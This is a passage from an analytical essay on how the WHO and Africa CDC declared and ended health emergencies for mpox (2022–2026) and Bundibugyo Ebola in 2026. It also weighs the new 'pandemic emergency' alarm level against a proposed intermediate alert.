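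He listed the three criteria where Article 12 lists the Annex 2 questionnaire. This made no practical difference, because the outbreak would plainly have passed the questionnaire and he had to apply the definition anyway.

The decision was therefore lawful, and the Regulations do not let a majority of the committee block a declaration. A legal challenge would have had to show that the outbreak did not meet the definition, which would have been difficult because so many countries were affected. It is easier to question why Tedros accepted the committee's advice in June. The outbreak was smaller then, but the risk of international spread was already obvious.

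He issued the declaration with separate recommendations for four groups of countries: those without recent cases, those with imported cases or spread between people, those where animals might infect people, and those able to manufacture vaccines, treatments or tests. He advised patients and their contacts to avoid most travel, with exceptions for urgent medical care and some cross-border workers. The WHO advised against other travel restrictions.

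### Did he overrule the committee?

The written report included the members' arguments but not how many took each side. Tedros gave the numbers only when Helen Branswell, who had asked in 2019 whether any member of the Ebola committee wanted a declaration, asked how this committee had divided. He said that the members each stated a position but did not vote, because voting would mean that they were making the decision. Since they had not agreed, he had acted "as a tie-breaker".

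Mike Ryan, the head of the WHO's emergencies programme, told reporters that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had reached no consensus. But Hemmat et al. describe the decision as the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration. Each description is partly right. The committee had given no collective advice for Tedros to reject, but he acknowledged that a simple majority of its members opposed a declaration, so he was not breaking a tie.

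On one reading, the Director-General's role worked as intended. If he could declare an emergency only when the experts agreed, a few cautious members could block a declaration when the evidence was incomplete, as it usually is early in an outbreak. COVID-19 had shown how harmful waiting for agreement could be. Tedros also defended his decision in public and published the case against it. That made him easier to hold to account than in June 2019, when he had accepted the Ebola committee's advice and left its acting chair to explain it.

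The other reading is that the Director-General made the committee look dispensable. Governments might wonder why it met if nine of its 15 members could not dissuade him. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, published a commentary asking why he had declared an emergency against the majority's view and suggesting that after COVID-19 he was like a general "fighting the last war". This is a guess about his motives, but he did have an incentive to declare early, because critics had blamed the WHO for declaring too late over Ebola in 2014 and 2019 and over COVID-19 in 2020. A Director-General who expects such criticism may come to prefer risking a false alarm to declaring late.

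The first reading is more convincing, though this case is not a hard test of it. Six members supported Tedros, and their reasons were at least as close to the legal definition as the majority's. No Director-General has yet declared an emergency against a united committee, which would be much harder to defend. A divided committee leaves the Director-General more freedom, but it can still show which facts are in dispute and which objections the Director-General has to answer. Because Tedros had disclosed the split, outsiders could also see that he had departed from the majority and demand an explanation.

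He continued to consult the committee afterwards. According to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022), its members agreed by consensus on 20 October that the event still met the criteria for an emergency. This suggests that the disagreement did no lasting damage to his work with the committee. It is weaker evidence that he had been right in July, because the members were now considering whether to keep an existing emergency in place. Some may have thought it unwise to end one after three months even if they would not have declared it.

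### Why cases fell

New cases in Europe and North America began to fall in July and August 2022, but in the United Kingdom the fall began too early for the declaration to have caused it. *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence* (Brand, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2023) found that cases there peaked in the week beginning 11 July, before the committee met for the second time.

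Brand and colleagues fitted a model of sexual networks to British case records. They estimated how many people each infected man would infect through sex with other men if nobody were immune:

| Date | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2022 | 5.16 | 2.96–9.24 |
| Immediately before the declaration | 3.02 | 1.94–4.31 |
| Immediately after the declaration | 1.98 | 1.06–3.42 |

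By this estimate, transmission had fallen by about 40% before Tedros declared an emergency, which the researchers attribute to men with symptoms avoiding risky contact as they learned about the disease. This supports the opponents' argument that the warnings since May were already working, at least in one country. The further drop estimated after 23 July is weak evidence that the declaration helped. The researchers had built that date into the model as a point where behaviour could change suddenly, and they did not test whether another date would fit as well. The two intervals also overlap so much that there may have been little or no further drop.

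Immunity is another possible explanation for the decline. The small number of men who have very many partners tend to catch the virus early and pass it to many others. Once enough of them have recovered and become immune, the virus has fewer chances to spread, even though most other men have never had it. Murayama and colleagues calculated in *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* (2024) that an outbreak could start to decline this way after infecting fewer than 1% of sexually active men who have sex with men, even without vaccination or changes in behaviour.

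Immunity probably does not explain the whole fall in cases. *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the competing models. A Dutch model without behaviour change reproduced the timing of the peak in the Netherlands, but cases fell faster than it predicted. In Britain, Brand and colleagues' model could fit the complete record without behaviour change, but its forecasts were worse. *Behavior change and infection induced immunity led to the decline* (2026), a study of Berlin, found that behaviour change and immunity from infection both mattered and that vaccination contributed little to the initial decline there.

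In the models that Lin and colleagues reviewed, the estimated share of cases prevented by vaccination ranged from about 7% in the Netherlands to as much as 79% in Washington, DC. Pooling the results, they estimated that vaccination and behaviour change together prevented 55% of cases, but all the estimates came from four high-income countries. In Britain, the first doses came too late to explain why cases peaked, but Brand and colleagues thought vaccination had prevented a second wave once men returned to their usual habits.

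The declaration may have contributed by making more people cautious or by speeding up vaccine purchases, particularly where cases were still rising in late July. But no comparable group of countries went without a declaration, and the declaration overlapped with health campaigns, vaccination and growing immunity. The studies can estimate how much behaviour change and vaccination helped, but not how much of either would have happened without Tedros's announcement.

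### The end of the emergency

When the committee met for the fifth time, on 10 May 2023, countries had reported almost 90% fewer cases in the previous three months than in the three months before that. The members advised ending the emergency, and Tedros did so the next day, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*. He also issued revised temporary recommendations for the transition, which the Regulations allow after an emergency has ended.

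The members still had serious concerns because they did not know how long immunity lasted, and many low-income countries lacked vaccines, medicines and tests. They also noted that countries had brought the outbreak under control "largely in the absence of outside funding support" (WHO). That was disappointing for the members who had hoped in July 2022 that a declaration would release money.

Later events gave some support to the opponents, who had doubted that a declaration would do much to strengthen surveillance, laboratories and outbreak response in West and Central Africa. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the Independent Panel's finding that wealthy countries vaccinated their own populations after the 2022 declaration while the DRC had no vaccine. Cases in the DRC were rising again by 2023, and the virus was spreading in new ways. Els Torreele,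 who wrote the panel's report, said that "nobody was really listening until August 2024", when Tedros declared a second mpox emergency.

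## Mpox, 2024: two bodies declare the same emergency

On 13 August 2024, one day before Tedros declared his second mpox emergency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the health agency of the African Union (AU), declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security". The agency had never used this power before, and two years earlier the WHO had urged African governments not to rush to grant it.

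### Where the power came from

The AU founded Africa CDC in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic, in which the WHO had been slow to declare an emergency. It began as a technical body with little independence. During COVID-19 it helped African countries buy vaccines directly, because doses from COVAX, the international sharing scheme, were arriving late. In February 2022 African heads of state backed plans to make it an autonomous agency, and later that year the AU gave it the power to declare continental emergencies.

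Ahmed Ogwell Ouma, then acting director of Africa CDC, told reporters that the agency wanted the power to declare emergencies because the AU could not start its emergency procedures, such as recruiting response teams and buying medicines, without a formal declaration, which only national governments and the WHO could make. Adepoju (2022), in *The Fuss Over Who Should Declare Public Health Emergencies in Africa*, adds that a regional declaration by the WHO would have fitted the continent badly, since the WHO assigns seven African countries, including Egypt and Sudan, to its Eastern Mediterranean region.

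The WHO's Regional Office for Africa objected in June 2022, while about 40 African health ministers were discussing the change. WHO country offices had briefed ministers before the meeting, and about a dozen of them then called for limits on Africa CDC's independence. *WHO makes push to limit Africa CDC's power* (Jerving, 2022) describes a copy of the briefing note, in which the WHO warned that a second source of declarations could confuse governments, duplicate the WHO's role and carry a "significant associated risk" for travel and trade. Abdou Salam Gueye, the regional office's emergency director, thought the confusion might delay countermeasures. The office also feared that more declarations would isolate African countries, as the Omicron travel bans had a few months earlier.

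A WHO spokesperson said that the organisation was "not against" the power but wanted more discussion of an "unprecedented arrangement". The spokesperson added that no other region was considering one, though the European Union introduced a similar power that year. One person close to the talks called the briefing a "willful disruption" of an AU process. Another found it odd that the WHO defended the existing Regulations in Addis Ababa, where the AU has its headquarters, while helping to amend them in Geneva.

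The fear of isolation was reasonable, because a government that wanted to close its border could cite two emergency declarations instead of one. But the WHO's own declarations carry the same risk, and the WHO has never proposed to stop making them.

### 13 and 14 August 2024

The outbreak that prompted both declarations centred on the DRC, where a new variant of the virus, clade Ib, was spreading through heterosexual and other close contact. Between January and early August, 13 African countries reported 17,541 cases and 517 deaths, although laboratories had confirmed only 2,822 of the cases. Cases were up 160% on the same period of 2023, according to the South African Presidency (2024). Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda had found their first ever cases. In the DRC, children under 15 made up about 60% of cases.

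Africa CDC's Director-General, Jean Kaseya, said his agency had consulted at least 600 people, according to Health Policy Watch's *In Historic Step* (2024). His formal advisory body, an Emergency Consultative Group of African and international experts, met on 12 August and unanimously recommended a declaration. Its chair, the South African epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim, acknowledged that weak surveillance had left the group with incomplete data. The members estimated that clinicians were diagnosing more than half of all cases from symptoms alone, according to CIDRAP's *Africa CDC declares public health emergency for mpox*.

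The WHO's Emergency Committee met two days later, and Tedros followed its advice the same day. The *Public health round-up* of September 2024 quotes his reasons, including the new variant, its rapid spread in the eastern DRC and the cases in neighbouring countries.

The dates give only weak support to the idea that Africa CDC forced the WHO to act. Tedros had said on 7 August that he was considering a declaration, a day before Kaseya told journalists that he was considering one too, and the WHO committee's meeting was already scheduled when Kaseya made his announcement. The African declaration may have made it harder for the WHO committee to refuse, but the outbreak had also killed far more people than the one that had divided the earlier committee in July 2022.

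Kaseya's own explanation, given on 8 August and quoted by Think Global Health, was that "we don't want to be abandoned again." Chatham House's *The global response to the mpox outbreak in Africa* (2024) describes the grievance that the WHO declared the first mpox emergency only once cases had surged in rich countries, and ended it in May 2023 while many Africans were still falling ill. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, who speaks for the AU on pandemics, welcomed the WHO's new declaration but wanted it to "correct the unfair treatment" of 2022.

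Some of this unfairness comes from the legal definition and would persist even under an impartial Director-General. Article 1 requires an "extraordinary" event, and a disease that has killed people in the same districts for decades can look ordinary until it appears in London or Madrid.

### Two tests for one outbreak

Africa CDC's statute allows it to declare an emergency but gives no definition or criteria, so the Emergency Consultative Group wrote its own for mpox.

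| | WHO | Africa CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the definition | Article 1 of the IHR | The advisers on mpox |
| The event | Extraordinary | Significant |
| Risk | To other states, through international spread of disease | To other countries |
| Response | Potentially requires international coordination | Requires immediate action across the continent |
| Who decides | The Director-General, under Article 12 | The statute names no official; in practice its Director-General |
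| Whom the decision-maker must consult | The affected states and, in most cases, the Emergency Committee | The affected states and, "as appropriate", others |

Africa CDC's test is easier to meet in one respect, since many events are significant without being extraordinary. It is stricter about the response, because the event must require joint action now, while under Article 1 it is enough that the event might.

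The African advisers also listed nine areas to assess. Besides severity and transmission, these included public fear, economic and social effects, and whether countries could get vaccines and tests. WHO committees have also weighed some of these broader factors, and lawyers have criticised them for considering factors that the IHR definition does not mention. Africa CDC's advisers could consider them openly. Both groups met in private, and Africa CDC's was about the size of a typical WHO committee (CIDRAP counted 16 members).

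### Did the declarations conflict?

The confusion that the WHO had predicted did not last, if it occurred at all. In September 2024 the WHO and Africa CDC launched a joint response plan with a single team, budget and monitoring system (WHO AFRO, *African CDC and WHO launch joint continental plan*). By August 2025 Ngongo, Boum and colleagues (2025) had described the two announcements as a joint declaration in *Still not over*. Their account is not independent, since they worked for Africa CDC and the WHO and Kaseya was one of them, but the two institutions would be unlikely to have published it if they were at odds.

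Nobody can say whether Africa CDC's declaration isolated countries, because the WHO declared its own emergency a day later and any government that restricted travel afterwards could have been reacting to either. A fair test would need an outbreak that only Africa CDC declared an emergency.

The short interval also makes it hard to tell what the African declaration added. Ouma said in 2022 that a WHO declaration would also start the AU's procedures. If so, Africa CDC's declaration in August 2024 could have started them at most one day earlier. The AU had already approved emergency money by the time Kaseya spoke. Georgetown scholar Lawrence Gostin thought a regional declaration made sense because African health authorities are closer to the people affected, but he told Think Global Health that neither a regional nor a WHO declaration "automatically unleash[es] additional powers or resources".

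In May 2026 the WHO declared first, although one of the main arguments for giving Africa CDC its own power to declare emergencies had been that the WHO was too slow. Tedros declared an emergency over Bundibugyo Ebola on 17 May. Africa CDC declared its own on Monday 18 May, according to Bernama's *Africa CDC Declares Ebola Outbreak Public Health Emergency Of Continental Security*.

### Habibi's argument

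Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* (2026) introduces Roojin Habibi's essay on the regional power, published in *AJIL Unbound*. Habibi, the lab's research director for global health law, was one of the sixteen scholars who had called many of the 2020 travel bans illegal, and later served on an expert committee that reviewed proposed amendments to the IHR. The committee had doubts about adding regional alerts to the Regulations because Directors-General had already used the existing power for outbreaks largely confined to one region.

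Habibi thinks Africa CDC's power has to be judged on more than its practical use. The rest of the world had repeatedly failed to act on emergencies that mostly threatened Africans, and the new power let African governments state for themselves that their people needed urgent protection. On this view, the power is legitimate even if it duplicates the WHO's.

Critics have long complained that WHO committees meet in private and apply their criteria inconsistently, and Africa CDC's rules are looser still. Its statute contains no criteria for declaring an emergency, so the advisers on the next outbreak could replace the criteria their predecessors wrote. Because a declaration can harm a country's economy and reputation, Habibi wants governments to negotiate the criteria and put them into law.

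Like the WHO, Africa CDC also lacks the means to respond to an emergency on its own. Kaseya estimated in August 2024 that the continent needed 10 million doses of vaccine, and only 200,000 were available. Neither declaration bound the companies that made the vaccine. If both organisations must appeal to the same donors, two declarations may do no more than one, and both come after years in which those donors paid little attention. Habibi worries that regional declarations will repeat this cycle of panic and neglect.

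The legal criticism is the more persuasive part. Africa CDC's press release on the 2026 Ebola emergency suggests that a routine is forming: Karim again chaired the advisers, and Africa CDC reported consulting the affected states, Ramaphosa and the head of the AU Commission. But a routine depends on the people who follow it, and a government that objected to a declaration would have no agreed test to argue from. The argument about money is weaker as a criticism of the regional power in particular, because it applies to any body that can only declare. (Bodies with overlapping powers to declare AI emergencies would have the same trouble.)

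### Two end dates

The two emergencies ran in parallel for a year. *Africa's second plan to stop mpox outbreaks through intensification, integration, and legacy* (Ngongo, Gaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups of advisers met on consecutive days in February 2025. Each unanimously recommended an extension, of three months for the WHO's emergency and six for Africa CDC's. Suspected cases had not yet begun to fall. African countries reported an average of 2,777 a week in the last four months of 2024 and 2,874 a week in the first four months of 2025.

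When cases fell, the two bodies disagreed about whether to end the emergency. On 4 September 2025 Africa CDC announced that it would keep its emergency in force. Tedros ended the WHO's the next day, citing sustained declines in cases and deaths. CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency* quotes him as adding that the worst-affected countries could now sustain their own response.

Africa CDC's advisers accepted that there had been progress, as weekly confirmed cases had dropped by 52% between the spring and the summer. But cases were surging in Ghana, Liberia, Kenya, Zambia and Tanzania, and the virus had spread to several more countries. Because Africa CDC is responsible for one continent, it had good reason to give these local outbreaks more weight than the WHO did.

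The advisers also had a different idea of what a declaration is for. ReliefWeb's *Mpox Still a Continental Emergency, Africa CDC Advisory Group Recommends* (2025) reports that they wanted to keep the emergency in place to preserve political will and mobilise resources, and feared that ending it too soon would reduce funding. Under the IHR, the decision depends on whether the event still meets the definition, but Africa CDC's statute contains no definition that would rule out such reasons.

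An emergency that officials maintain for its useful effects may never end, because money and attention are always useful. The advisers seem to have noticed this problem, since they also asked for a tiered alert system that would not rely on a single yes-or-no declaration. Kaseya did lift the emergency on 22 January 2026 (The New Times, *Mpox no longer a public health emergency in Africa*), four and a half months after the WHO lifted its own. He stressed that mpox remained endemic in several places (Raballa, 2026, *Africa lifts Mpox public health emergency after significant gains*).

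SSHAP's *African concerns are global concerns* says the different decisions raise the question of whose priorities count as global. A more charitable reading is that by September 2025 mpox may have been an emergency for Africa but no longer for the world, and having two bodies made it possible to state both. When the WHO ended the first mpox emergency in May 2023, no continental declaration remained in force.

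### Is a declaration a sign of failure?

On 30 October 2026 the Independent Panel, which had reviewed the response to COVID-19, published its mpox report, *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Its co-chair Helen Clark said at the launch that "preventable health emergencies are a sign of failure" and that by the time anyone declares one, it is too late for many people. The report's author, Els Torreele, also called a declaration a failure to stop an outbreak at its source. Cullinan reports that they want governments to pay for research into neglected diseases and for community health workers who can spot outbreaks early.

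Mpox fits this description well. Doctors had known about the disease for half a century, a vaccine existed, and cases in the DRC were visibly rising more than a year before August 2024. Refining the criteria for declaring an emergency would not have made up for that neglect.

The claim is less convincing in general. Clark limited it to preventable emergencies, and some are hard to prevent, because the first sign of a new virus may be a hospital ward full of patients. Article 1 also requires only a risk, so a Director-General can declare an emergency while there is still time to contain it. Torreele conceded that it "remains important to call out when an outbreak is out of control", though an alarm is more useful before that point. And if governments treated every declaration as an admission of failure, officials would have one more reason to delay declaring an emergency, as the WHO did over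 Ebola in 2014.

Declarations can also lead to lasting measures that help with prevention. During the 2024 emergency, the WHO and its partners set up a mechanism for allocating scarce mpox vaccine. WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) describes the permanent stockpile that grew out of it. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, pays for the stockpile, and any country can use it. The partners launched it on 27 August 2026, four years after the first mpox declaration, and planned to start operating it in September.

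## From one alarm level to two: the pandemic emergency

On 19 September 2025, two weeks after Tedros ended the second mpox emergency, the WHO gained a second alarm level. The Director-General can now find that a PHEIC is also a "pandemic emergency". Most critics of the old system had instead asked for a level below the PHEIC that would warn the world earlier.

### The trouble with a yes-or-no alarm

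For twenty years the Director-General could only declare a PHEIC or decline to. Lundgren and colleagues mention that the system is often criticized for this binary approach and for its opaque procedure.

The WHO publishes notices called Disease Outbreak News and shares its assessments with governments on a secure website, the Event Information Site, so critics were a little unfair to complain that the world got no official warning until an event reached the threshold. But the WHO cannot issue temporary recommendations without a PHEIC, and a refusal to declare one can sound reassuring even when the experts are worried. In October 2018, the committee on Ebola in the DRC advised against a declaration while warning that the outbreak would probably get much worse.

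With only one alarm level, the WHO also had to use the same declaration for very different events, such as COVID-19 and the 2019 Ebola outbreak, which the committee's chair called a regional emergency. A government far from an outbreak had to read the recommendations to find out how much it was supposed to do.

Finally, having only one alarm level made every decision politically fraught. A committee that was seriously concerned had to choose between no formal alarm and the strongest one, which might lead to travel bans. Members faced this choice over the new coronavirus in January 2020 and over mpox in June 2022, and both times they advised against a declaration.

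### Proposals for a lesser alert

On 23 January 2020 the coronavirus committee argued that an intermediate alert level would better reflect an outbreak's severity and the measures it required, and would help to coordinate research (WHO). A week later it asked WHO to keep exploring the idea without reopening negotiations on the Regulations, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020). An alert created that way would have had no basis in the Regulations and could not have carried temporary recommendations, so it would have resembled the notices WHO was already publishing.

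The World Health Assembly then asked the Director-General to study other ways of alerting the world, and the WHO consulted its members in January 2021. The Review Committee on the COVID-19 response used the results. Its rapporteur was Preben Aavitsland, who had explained to reporters the June 2019 refusal to declare the Ebola outbreak an emergency.

The committee's chair set out the arguments for and against an intermediate alert in a presentation to member states (Wieler (2021), in *IHR Review Committee on the Functioning of the IHR*). Such an alert could let countries prepare in stages and raise money in proportion to the danger. It might also encourage them to report outbreaks, because they would have less reason to fear travel bans. But nobody had settled who would issue the alert, on what criteria, or what the WHO would then do that it was not doing already. The debate might also distract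 governments from a bigger problem, their failure to follow the existing rules. And a lesser alert could mislead people about an outbreak that was still mild or confined to one region but already needed the world's attention.

A milder label is unlikely to improve reporting as hoped, because many governments restricted travel in early 2020 without waiting for a declaration and would have done so even if a milder label had been available.

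The committee decided against a new level. According to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021), it recommended that the WHO share its risk assessments more assertively, either in Disease Outbreak News or in a new "World Alert and Response Notice" setting out what countries should do. It also said that Emergency Committees need not reach a consensus and should report divergent views. This would address part of the same problem more simply than a new level, since a divided committee could warn governments by publishing its disagreement.

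Member states remained interested. Devex's *WHO working group proposes ways to boost health emergencies response* describes a proposal that they discuss whether intermediate or regional alerts were feasible. In 2022 governments began to negotiate amendments to the Regulations, prompted by a package from the United States (which later rejected the result), and submitted more than 300 proposals. Several would have created new kinds of alert. In February 2023 a second Review Committee assessed them (WHO):

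| Proposal | The committee's main objections |
|---|---|
| A "potential" PHEIC | Article 1 already covers potential emergencies, and governments get advance notice when a committee is about to meet |
| An intermediate alert | The Event Information Site already serves this purpose, and the public might not understand an alert that meant more than a risk but less than a PHEIC |
| A regional emergency | The WHO's regions do not match those of other organisations, the alert would lead only to guidance, and Directors-General had already declared PHEICs over regional events |

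The committee accepted that an intermediate alert might give the Director-General another useful tool. But it found only "limited or mixed evidence" that graded alerts in other kinds of emergency had improved governments' response, and cited a 2021 commentary in *The Lancet* on the problems with traffic-light systems, which use colours to mark successive levels of alarm. The committee's point about the Event Information Site is weaker than it looks, because the public cannot read the site, so a government can ignore a notice there without explaining itself to voters.

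### Why states dropped it

The idea of an alert below the PHEIC stayed in the negotiations until their last weeks. Governments moved it to informal meetings during the fourth round, according to Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform*, and at the fifth the WHO's staff briefed them on a "public health alert – PHEIC – pandemic continuum" (WHO). The draft of April 2024 still had three levels: an "early action alert" for events that did not meet the definition of a PHEIC, the PHEIC itself, and the pandemic emergency (Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*). That month the negotiators reported convergence on many topics, including the continuum (WHO (2024)). But the text that the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 June contained only the PHEIC and the pandemic emergency.

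Much of the drafting took place in private, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Two expert committees had doubted that a lesser alert would change what governments did, and nobody had specified an action that only this alert would trigger. Time was also short. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) observes that governments adopted only the small fraction of proposals that they considered a priority and could agree on in the time available. Many developing countries cared more about access to vaccines and money than about the number of alarm levels. The pandemic emergency had a clearer purpose, because it answered the complaint that the WHO had no authority to declare a pandemic.

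### Would a lesser alert have helped?

The decision model used earlier for MERS and Zika can show what a lesser alert would change. Suppose a full declaration does 15 units of harm if the threat is not real and averts 100 if it is. Suppose a lesser alert does only 2 units of harm as a false alarm, because few governments would close their borders over it, but averts only 40 if the threat is real, because governments would also prepare less. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the expected gain from either step is p times the harm averted, minus (1 − p) times the harm done by a false alarm.

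| Probability that the threat is real | Gain from a full declaration | Gain from a lesser alert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −11.6 | −0.7 | Neither |
| 10% | −3.5 | 2.2 | Lesser alert |
| 15% | 2.3 | 4.3 | Lesser alert |
| 25% | 13.8 | 8.5 | Full declaration |

If the full declaration were the only option, the Director-General should use it above 13%. With both available, the best policy is to issue the lesser alert from about 5% and the full declaration from about 18%, so the first warning comes earlier but the full declaration comes later. The model does not include the possibility of upgrading the alert a few days afterwards, which would reduce the harm from that delay.

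The result depends heavily on whether governments would act on a lesser alert. If the alert averted a harm of 5 instead of 40, it would never be the best choice. Below 29% it would do more harm than good, and above 29% a full declaration would be far better. Governments reacted slowly to the PHEIC of January 2020, which suggests that many would have done little in response to a milder alert.

### The definition of a pandemic emergency

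The amended Article 1, reprinted in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), defines a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four further criteria:

1. It has spread widely "to and within multiple States", or there is a high risk that it will.
2. It is exceeding, or is at high risk of exceeding, the capacity of those states' health systems to respond.
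3. It is causing, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption, including disruption to international traffic and trade.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

An event must meet all four criteria. The words "to and within" mean that a few imported cases in many countries are not enough, though the Regulations don't specify how many states count as "multiple". The 2022 mpox outbreak would probably have met the first criterion, because it spread within dozens of countries, but not the second, because few patients needed hospital care.

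Border closures disrupt traffic and trade, so governments that impose stricter measures than the WHO advises could help to turn a PHEIC into a pandemic emergency under the third criterion. A Director-General might then have to declare one partly because governments had ignored the WHO's advice.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up. The fourth is stricter because the event must *require* enhanced international action, whereas an ordinary PHEIC need only "potentially require" a coordinated response. It is also the least factual of the four. Doctors can count cases and hospital beds, but deciding whether an outbreak requires "equitable" action means judging how governments ought to treat one another.

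### How the Director-General decides

The Director-General determines whether the event is a PHEIC. If it is, under Article 12 the Director-General must then decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency, based on the same five factors. The two decisions can come on the same day. The Emergency Committee may give its views on both, but the Director-General alone decides. Tedros first had to make the second decision in May 2026, over Bundibugyo Ebola.

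The affected state has a smaller role in the second decision. The rules on consulting it and allowing 48 hours for agreement mention only the PHEIC. This matters little if the Director-General takes both decisions together, but a state whose outbreak worsened months later might have no clear right to be consulted again.

The amendments are equally vague about lowering the alarm level. The Director-General can end an emergency that no longer meets "the relevant definition", which suggests that a pandemic emergency could revert to an ordinary PHEIC, but no article describes that step.

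### Does the higher level have legal consequences?

Under the International Health Regulations, declaring a pandemic emergency has almost no legal effect beyond that of declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The articles on temporary recommendations and on the response apply to a PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency", without distinguishing between the two. The recommendations are non-binding at both levels, and the WHO and governments have the same duties. These articles don't oblige governments to collaborate more at the higher level, although Health Policy Watch's *The world has won new regulations to protect against pandemics finally passed* reported that the new level would trigger more effective international collaboration.

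The consequences were supposed to come from a second treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025. The agreement uses the same definition and has no alarm procedure of its own, so a determination under the Regulations would automatically trigger duties for its parties. The most important duty concerns medical supplies. During a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that join a system for sharing pathogens would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. In return, they would get samples and genetic data for developing their products.

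Governments have yet to agree on the annex setting out how this system works, and no state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. They had meant to finish it by the May 2026 Assembly. In July they made progress but agreed that they needed more discussions (WHO (2026)). WHO's *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG)* (2026) lists a later round for 2–13 November. Once the Assembly has adopted the annex, 60 states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. In April 2025, Habibi and colleagues called the higher level's legal consequences "largely uncertain", and a pandemic emergency still triggers no duties under the agreement.

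If the agreement takes effect, it will be harder to keep the decision free of outside pressure. In 2009 the move to phase 6 activated vaccine contracts from which companies profited. A pandemic emergency would instead oblige participating companies to give some products away. They might therefore prefer that the Director-General not declare one, while countries without vaccine would have reason to press for a declaration. Gopakumar (2024), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, objected that a draft of the agreement limited benefit sharing to pandemics and imposed no such obligation during a PHEIC. Such a rule would exclude outbreaks like the African mpox emergency of 2024 unless the Director-General found that they met all four criteria.

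### Two hypothetical outbreaks

Suppose a new virus passes from cattle to people, and then from patients to anyone who nurses them. Two neighbouring countries report 300 cases, and a third of the patients die. Hospitals near the border are full, and trade across it has collapsed.

Now suppose a new strain of influenza spreads through the air. Six countries on three continents report 4,000 cases, and the virus is circulating within all six. About 1% of patients die. Hospitals are full in only one city, but cases are doubling every five days.

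| Test | Cattle virus | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
| The three tests for a PHEIC | Met | Met |
| Communicable disease | Yes | Yes |
| Wide spread to and within multiple states | No, and close contact makes it unlikely | Yes |
| Overloaded health systems | Yes, near the border | High risk |
| Substantial disruption | Yes, in the region | High risk |
| Requires enhanced international action | Arguable | Yes |
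| Level reached | PHEIC | Pandemic emergency |

The cattle virus is far deadlier to those who catch it, but the higher level depends mainly on the scale of an event. The higher level also requires a communicable disease, so a radiation leak that made people ill in twenty countries could be a PHEIC but never a pandemic emergency.

A month earlier, the cattle virus might have caused a dozen cases in one district. A Director-General who was worried but unsure whether the outbreak was "extraordinary" could only have declared a PHEIC or made no formal determination, as before the amendment.

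### A level above instead of below

The best defence of the amendment is that it in effect makes a PHEIC the intermediate level of alarm. When the Director-General declares a PHEIC but finds that it is not a pandemic emergency, governments learn that the event is serious but, at least for now, not a threat on the scale of COVID-19. This answers the complaint that regional outbreaks and pandemics received the same alarm, and it may make a PHEIC easier to declare. It does not bring earlier warning, because governments left the three tests for a PHEIC unchanged.

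Governments may also wait for the higher level before acting. In 2020, nearly all national states of emergency came after early March, although the WHO had declared a PHEIC in January. A minister who wants to delay could now point out that the WHO has not declared a pandemic emergency. The Director-General can reduce this risk by relying on the words "high risk" to declare early, but that would take more confidence than committees have usually shown.

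The case for few levels rests on similar worries. Each new level adds a threshold for experts to argue over and governments to lobby about, as the WHO found with its six influenza phases in 2009. A middle level also gives a divided committee an easy compromise. In January 2020 that compromise would have produced some warning a week earlier, but during the Ebola outbreak in 2018 and 2019 it might have let the committee put off a full declaration even longer.

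A sensible rule is to add an alarm level only if someone must act differently when it is reached. By that rule, the early action alert was a weak proposal, and the pandemic emergency will be hard to justify until the Pandemic Agreement takes effect. The rule would also apply to an AI body, which could easily define several levels without deciding what companies or governments should do at each.

Governments can get more detail about an outbreak's risk without more alarm levels. The WHO already rates that risk separately for the affected country, its region and the world, as it did for Ebola in the DRC. It can revise these ratings whenever the evidence changes, without asking a committee whether the event meets a legal threshold.

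## Bundibugyo Ebola, 2026: a declaration before the committee met

Tedros first used the new two-level system on 17 May 2026, when he declared an emergency over Bundibugyo Ebola and found that it was not a pandemic emergency. The Emergency Committee met two days later. In 2018 and 2019 he had taken almost a year to declare an emergency over Ebola in the same part of the DRC. This time he took two days from the announcement of the laboratory results, but the virus had killed more than 6,000 people by early December.

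### From the first patient to the declaration

The longest delay in raising the alarm came before the WHO was involved. In an outbreak bulletin, WHO (2026) dated the first known patient's symptoms to 25 April and the laboratory confirmation to 14 May, almost three weeks later (though WHO calls it a four-week gap). Early symptoms resemble those of malaria or influenza, and local tests could detect only the more common Zaire species of Ebola virus. In *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu*, Liu (2026) recounted that samples had to travel more than 1,000 miles to Kinshasa, the capital, and that some arrived at the wrong temperature. Meanwhile, four health workers died within four days at one hospital in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri Province.

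On 15 May the DRC's health ministry announced that eight samples had tested positive for Bundibugyo virus. The same day, Uganda confirmed the virus in a traveller from the DRC who had died in a Kampala hospital the day before. Uganda confirmed a second case on 16 May. Tedros declared the emergency early on 17 May, convened the committee on 19 May and issued temporary recommendations on 22 May.

### The case for an emergency

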